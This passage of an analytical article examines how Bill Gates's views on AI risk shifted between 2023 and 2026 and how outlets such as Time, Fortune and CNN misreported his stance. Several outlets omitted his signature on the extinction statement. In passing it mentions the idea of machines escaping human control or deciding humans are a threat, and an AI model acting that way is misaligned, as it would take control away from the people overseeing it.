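| How soon? | A few decades after machines take over many jobs | AGI in a decade to a century; no more urgent than before | Perhaps not many years away; no date given |
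| Does precedent reassure? | He did not discuss it | Yes, it is the best reason for confidence | No, though past regulation offers models |
| Should development slow? | He did not discuss it | No, he opposed a pause | Probably, under a credible global plan, which he does not expect |

In all three years, Gates took loss of control seriously but worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Throughout, he also wanted governments to spread AI's benefits to the poor and doubted that the world would agree to slow down.

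Gates changed his mind about timing, about how well people would cope without new institutions, and about whether a slowdown would be desirable. The change in timing may be smaller than it sounds. A decade from March 2023 is 2033, only seven years after the August 2026 essay, so a fairly early arrival was always within his range. He seems to have stopped treating an early arrival as unlikely, but he has not given a new estimate.

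### What this says about 2023

Gates's remark to GeekWire suggests that he thought loss of control was distant when he signed the extinction statement, but it is weak evidence on its own. He was looking back after three years while explaining a change of mind, and people often remember their old opinions as simpler or further from their present ones than they were. The phrase "many years" is also vague, since it could mean ten or fifty.

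The later remark makes it a little more likely that Gates's calm in 2023 was sincere, though what he wrote in March and July 2023 is better evidence that it was. His alarm in 2026 does not show that he was hiding similar fears three years earlier, especially since he attributed much of it to events that year.

His later statements reveal much less about why he signed. He could have signed because he expected loss of control in thirty years and thought preparation would take that long, or because he worried mainly about terrorists with AI-designed diseases and the statement mentions pandemics. His views in 2026 fit either motive, and he could have had both.

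## Did the press describe his position correctly?

By July 2023, both Gates's signature on the extinction statement and his essay were public. Reporters could have told readers that he had recently backed the statement and that the essay was almost entirely about near-term risks, neither of which readers could learn from the essay's title. Of six outlets that covered the essay, only Time reported both.

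### Time and Fortune

Time published Henshall (2023), *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, on 11 July, the same day as the essay. Henshall went through the five risks and said Gates had left out longer-term ones, such as very powerful AI systems developing goals that conflict with humanity's. He wrote that the omission "doesn't necessarily mean that Gates doesn't take these risks seriously", citing as evidence Gates's signature on the extinction statement, which he quoted in full. He added that others who think about AI, such as the researcher Margaret Mitchell, share Gates's view that long-term worries should not crowd out immediate ones.

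The word "necessarily" is well chosen, because the signature alone shows little. But Henshall's claim that Gates addressed only near-term risks is slightly too strong, because Henshall did not mention the question about a hostile AI that Gates raised in the first paragraph of his essay. The headline is also less precise than the article, because it does not specify which risks Gates is not worried about.

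Henshall mentioned the signature in an article that was critical of Gates. He noted that Gates had "a lot riding on the future of AI" through Microsoft. He also criticised the essay for ignoring the outsourced workers in Kenya who had worked for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour, and the lawsuits accusing AI developers of using copyrighted work without consent.

Two days later, Fortune's report, *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023), began by saying that Gates was "dismissing fears the technology could destroy humanity and take over the world". "Dismissing" is wrong, because it means treating the fear as not worth answering, and Gates had called the question about a hostile AI fair and had written that such concerns "need to be taken seriously". Pringle could fairly have written that Gates played the fear down, since he went on to reassure his readers.

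Most of what follows in the article is accurate. Pringle quoted Gates at length on cars, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and reported what he wanted from governments. But the article does not mention that Gates had set the long-term risks aside, so readers could easily think his confidence about deepfakes and homework extended to human survival. The headline has a similar fault. It quotes his remark that the future is not as grim as some people think but omits that it is also not as rosy as others think, although Pringle included both halves further down.

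Pringle also described the pause letter, which Musk had signed and Gates opposed, but not the extinction statement, which Gates had signed. Fortune had covered the extinction statement six weeks earlier, in Meyer's article. In a February 2024 piece about what Gates would ask a time traveller, Fortune (2024) attributed the warning about a "risk of extinction" to "experts" and did not mention that Gates had endorsed it.

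### CNN and the reports that followed it

CNN's wording was milder than Fortune's but more misleading. In *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can't handle*, Kelly wrote that Gates "sounds less worried than some other executives in Silicon Valley", which fairly describes the essay's tone. She then wrote that prominent people in the industry had raised "doomsday scenarios", and gave as her example the tech leaders who had signed the extinction statement in late May, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. She quoted the whole statement but did not mention that Gates had also signed it, so anyone reading the article would assume that he had not.

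Kelly quoted Gates's answer from March that a machine could "possibly" decide humans were a threat, so her readers had some sign that he did not rule that out. But she introduced the quotation as Gates telling people not to panic, and he gave that answer before he signed the extinction statement.

Other outlets repeated the contrast. CNN's story ran in Canada on 13 July as CTV's *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can't handle* (2023). The same day, the financial news agency RTTNews published *Bill Gates Downplays Concerns Over AI Risks, Emphasizes Manageability* (2023), which is probably a rewrite of Kelly's report because it gives many of the same examples in the same order. It contrasts Gates with the people who signed in May, again naming Scott, and describes what they signed as a letter about "addressing AI risks". It omits the word "extinction", so readers could not tell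 what Gates and the signatories supposedly disagreed about. All three outlets' reports most likely trace back to one reporter's mistake, so they don't independently confirm one another.

Maginative, a website about AI, drew a similar contrast. McKay's article there, *Bill Gates thinks AI's risks are manageable if we act responsibly*, placed Gates between "AI doomers" like Hinton and optimists like Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher. This is a reasonable description of Gates's mood, since he had placed himself between the grim and the rosy views. But McKay also wrote that Gates was "unlike other prominent figures who have warned of existential threats", although Gates and Hinton had signed the same extinction statement. McKay was right that Gates's essay gave priority to governing narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, but wrong to infer from this that Gates had never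 joined a warning about anything else.

The technology site Thurrott wrote that, according to Gates, "we have nothing to fear", but its next paragraph quotes him as writing that "the risks are real".

A report could leave out the signature without misleading readers. The day after the essay appeared, WRAL TechWire, a business news site in North Carolina, covered it without mentioning that Gates had signed the statement. But it reported that he was focusing "for now" on present and near-term risks and that he thought more advanced AI would raise profound questions of its own, so readers would not have concluded that he had ruled out a catastrophe.

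| Outlet | Date (2023) | Headline or main claim | Mentions his signature? | Says he set long-term risks aside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 11 July | Gates "isn't too worried" about AI's risks | Yes | Yes |
| WRAL TechWire | 12 July | Gates believes the problems have solutions | No | Yes |
| CNN (Kelly) | By 13 July | The risks are "nothing we can't handle" | No, but quotes the statement | No |
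| Fortune (Pringle) | 13 July | Gates is "dismissing fears" that AI could destroy humanity | No | No |
| RTTNews | 13 July | Gates "downplays concerns" | No, but mentions the statement | No |
| Maginative (McKay) | No date | The risks are manageable "if we act responsibly" | No | Partly: he puts narrow AI first |

The timing of his signature may explain some of the omissions, because reporters who relied on the first-day coverage would not have seen his name. But his name had been on the public list for more than a month when the essay appeared.

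### Did anyone accuse him of contradicting himself?

None of these reports accuses Gates of contradicting himself, and no commentator elsewhere seems to have done so explicitly. The accusation would have been easy to make, since the extinction statement and his essay's title appeared within six weeks of each other. But most reporters left out his signature on the statement, which is the documented fault in the 2023 coverage, so they had no contradiction to point to. Henshall had both texts and explained how they fitted together.

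Gates's critics attacked him on grounds other than inconsistency. Musk had accused him of ignorance in response to one of his earlier essays, writing, "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is." Pringle quoted this in Fortune.

The press came closest to accusing Gates of inconsistency in August 2026, over how his view had changed in three years. According to Mediaite's *‘This is Insane!’ Bill Gates Shouts a Five-Alarm Warning About the Dangers*, the news site Semafor called his new essay a "striking" change from the time when he "first deemed the technology 'manageable'". His view had changed, but in 2023 he had called the risks manageable, not the technology, and he had been discussing those risks in public since at least 2015.

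In ABC News's *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, Hutchinson (2026) compared Gates's likely support for a credible global slowdown with his 2023 interview with the network, in which he "seemed to reject" a pause. This comparison is fair, and more precise than a general story about optimism turning to fear, because it concerns one policy and quotes him from both years. But the two positions are closer than they look, because in 2023 he objected to a pause that only "the good guys" would observe, and in 2026 he wanted a plan that covered everyone.

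Hutchinson also interviewed Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who thought that holding AI back until governments had built new agencies conflicted with Gates's line in the 2026 essay that "We do not have the luxury of moving slowly." Gizmodo took that line to mean that governments should prepare as fast as the technology develops. If so, the two are consistent, since a person can want governments to speed up and AI companies to slow down. Etzioni's practical worry still applies, because new agencies take time to build, and he would rather have existing ones adopt the right policies.

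He also asked whether taxing AI in America would let competitors get ahead and drive users to Chinese models. Gates had made much the same argument against the pause letter.

### The story of the converted optimist

Many reports on the August 2026 essay presented Gates as an optimist who had become alarmed. Axios called him "long one of technology's leading optimists". The Verge's *Bill Gates is deeply worried about AI* described a "staunch AI optimist" who had become "deeply pessimistic". GeekWire called his concern a "surprise twist". Pringle (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* that a "self-professed optimist" had adopted "a decidedly more cautious tone". Pringle did not return to the claim from three years earlier that Gates was dismissing fears for humanity's survival. If that claim had been right, the new essay would have been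 a much bigger shift than a change of tone.

Some outlets covered the essay differently. Gizmodo treated it as another in a series of long manifestos by tech leaders, and credited Gates with not writing "a sales pitch cloaked as a call for safety". The New York Times, in a story reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, called him the latest in "a string of tech luminaries" to speak out about the risks.

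Neither of those two reports mentions that he signed the extinction statement. The reports by Axios, GeekWire, Fortune, ABC News, Mediaite and the newsletter Tech Brew don't mention it either.

Much of the press's story of a conversion is fair, since Gates did change his mind on several important points. He also encouraged reporters to tell it that way, telling the New York Times that there was an irony in "innovation lover is scared" and that it might make his message "even more poignant".

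The signature was also less relevant in 2026 than in 2023. Most of the new essay was about jobs, crime and children, so reporters could cover it properly without mentioning the extinction statement. The same was true of the letter to Congress. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, began with job losses and listed all seven steps, none of which mentions extinction in Marsano's summary. Leaving out the signature matters more in reports that described how Gates's views had developed, because the signature is part of that history.

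Without it, Gates seems to have discovered the dangers of AI in 2026. The press had told a similar story about him eleven years earlier. After his Reddit session in January 2015, TheBlaze published *Billionaire Elon Musk Warned That Humanity ‘Should Be Concerned’ About This* (2015), with a headline that ended "Now Bill Gates Agrees". The article called him "frightened", a stronger word than his own "concerned". Readers who relied on headlines would therefore have thought Gates was alarmed in 2015, untroubled in 2023 and newly alarmed in 2026. His tone did vary about that much, but he believed throughout that machines might one day escape human control.

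Calling him "the latest" to speak out has a similar problem, because he had already joined a public warning three years before. Gates added to the confusion when he told Semafor he was in shock that he was "sort of the first one" to call the situation crazy. Tech Brew remarked that Amodei might disagree. Gates may have meant only the threat to jobs, which the extinction statement does not mention.

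"Pessimist" is also too simple a description of his position in 2026. In the GeekWire interview, he said "we are in heaven" in terms of productivity, and described questioning chatbots about sodium batteries at three in the morning. When asked whether he was still an optimist, he did not answer directly, but said he didn't think being pessimistic was helpful and that he was very concerned.

### What a reporter could have written in July 2023

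None of this needed a long article. A reporter did not have to know why Gates had signed, or decide whether he was right about deepfakes and jobs. One sentence would have been enough, provided that it mentioned the signature and made clear which risks he was calling manageable:

*Bill Gates, who recently signed a statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, wrote on Tuesday that nearer dangers such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and job losses are real but manageable, and set longer-term risks largely aside without dismissing them.*
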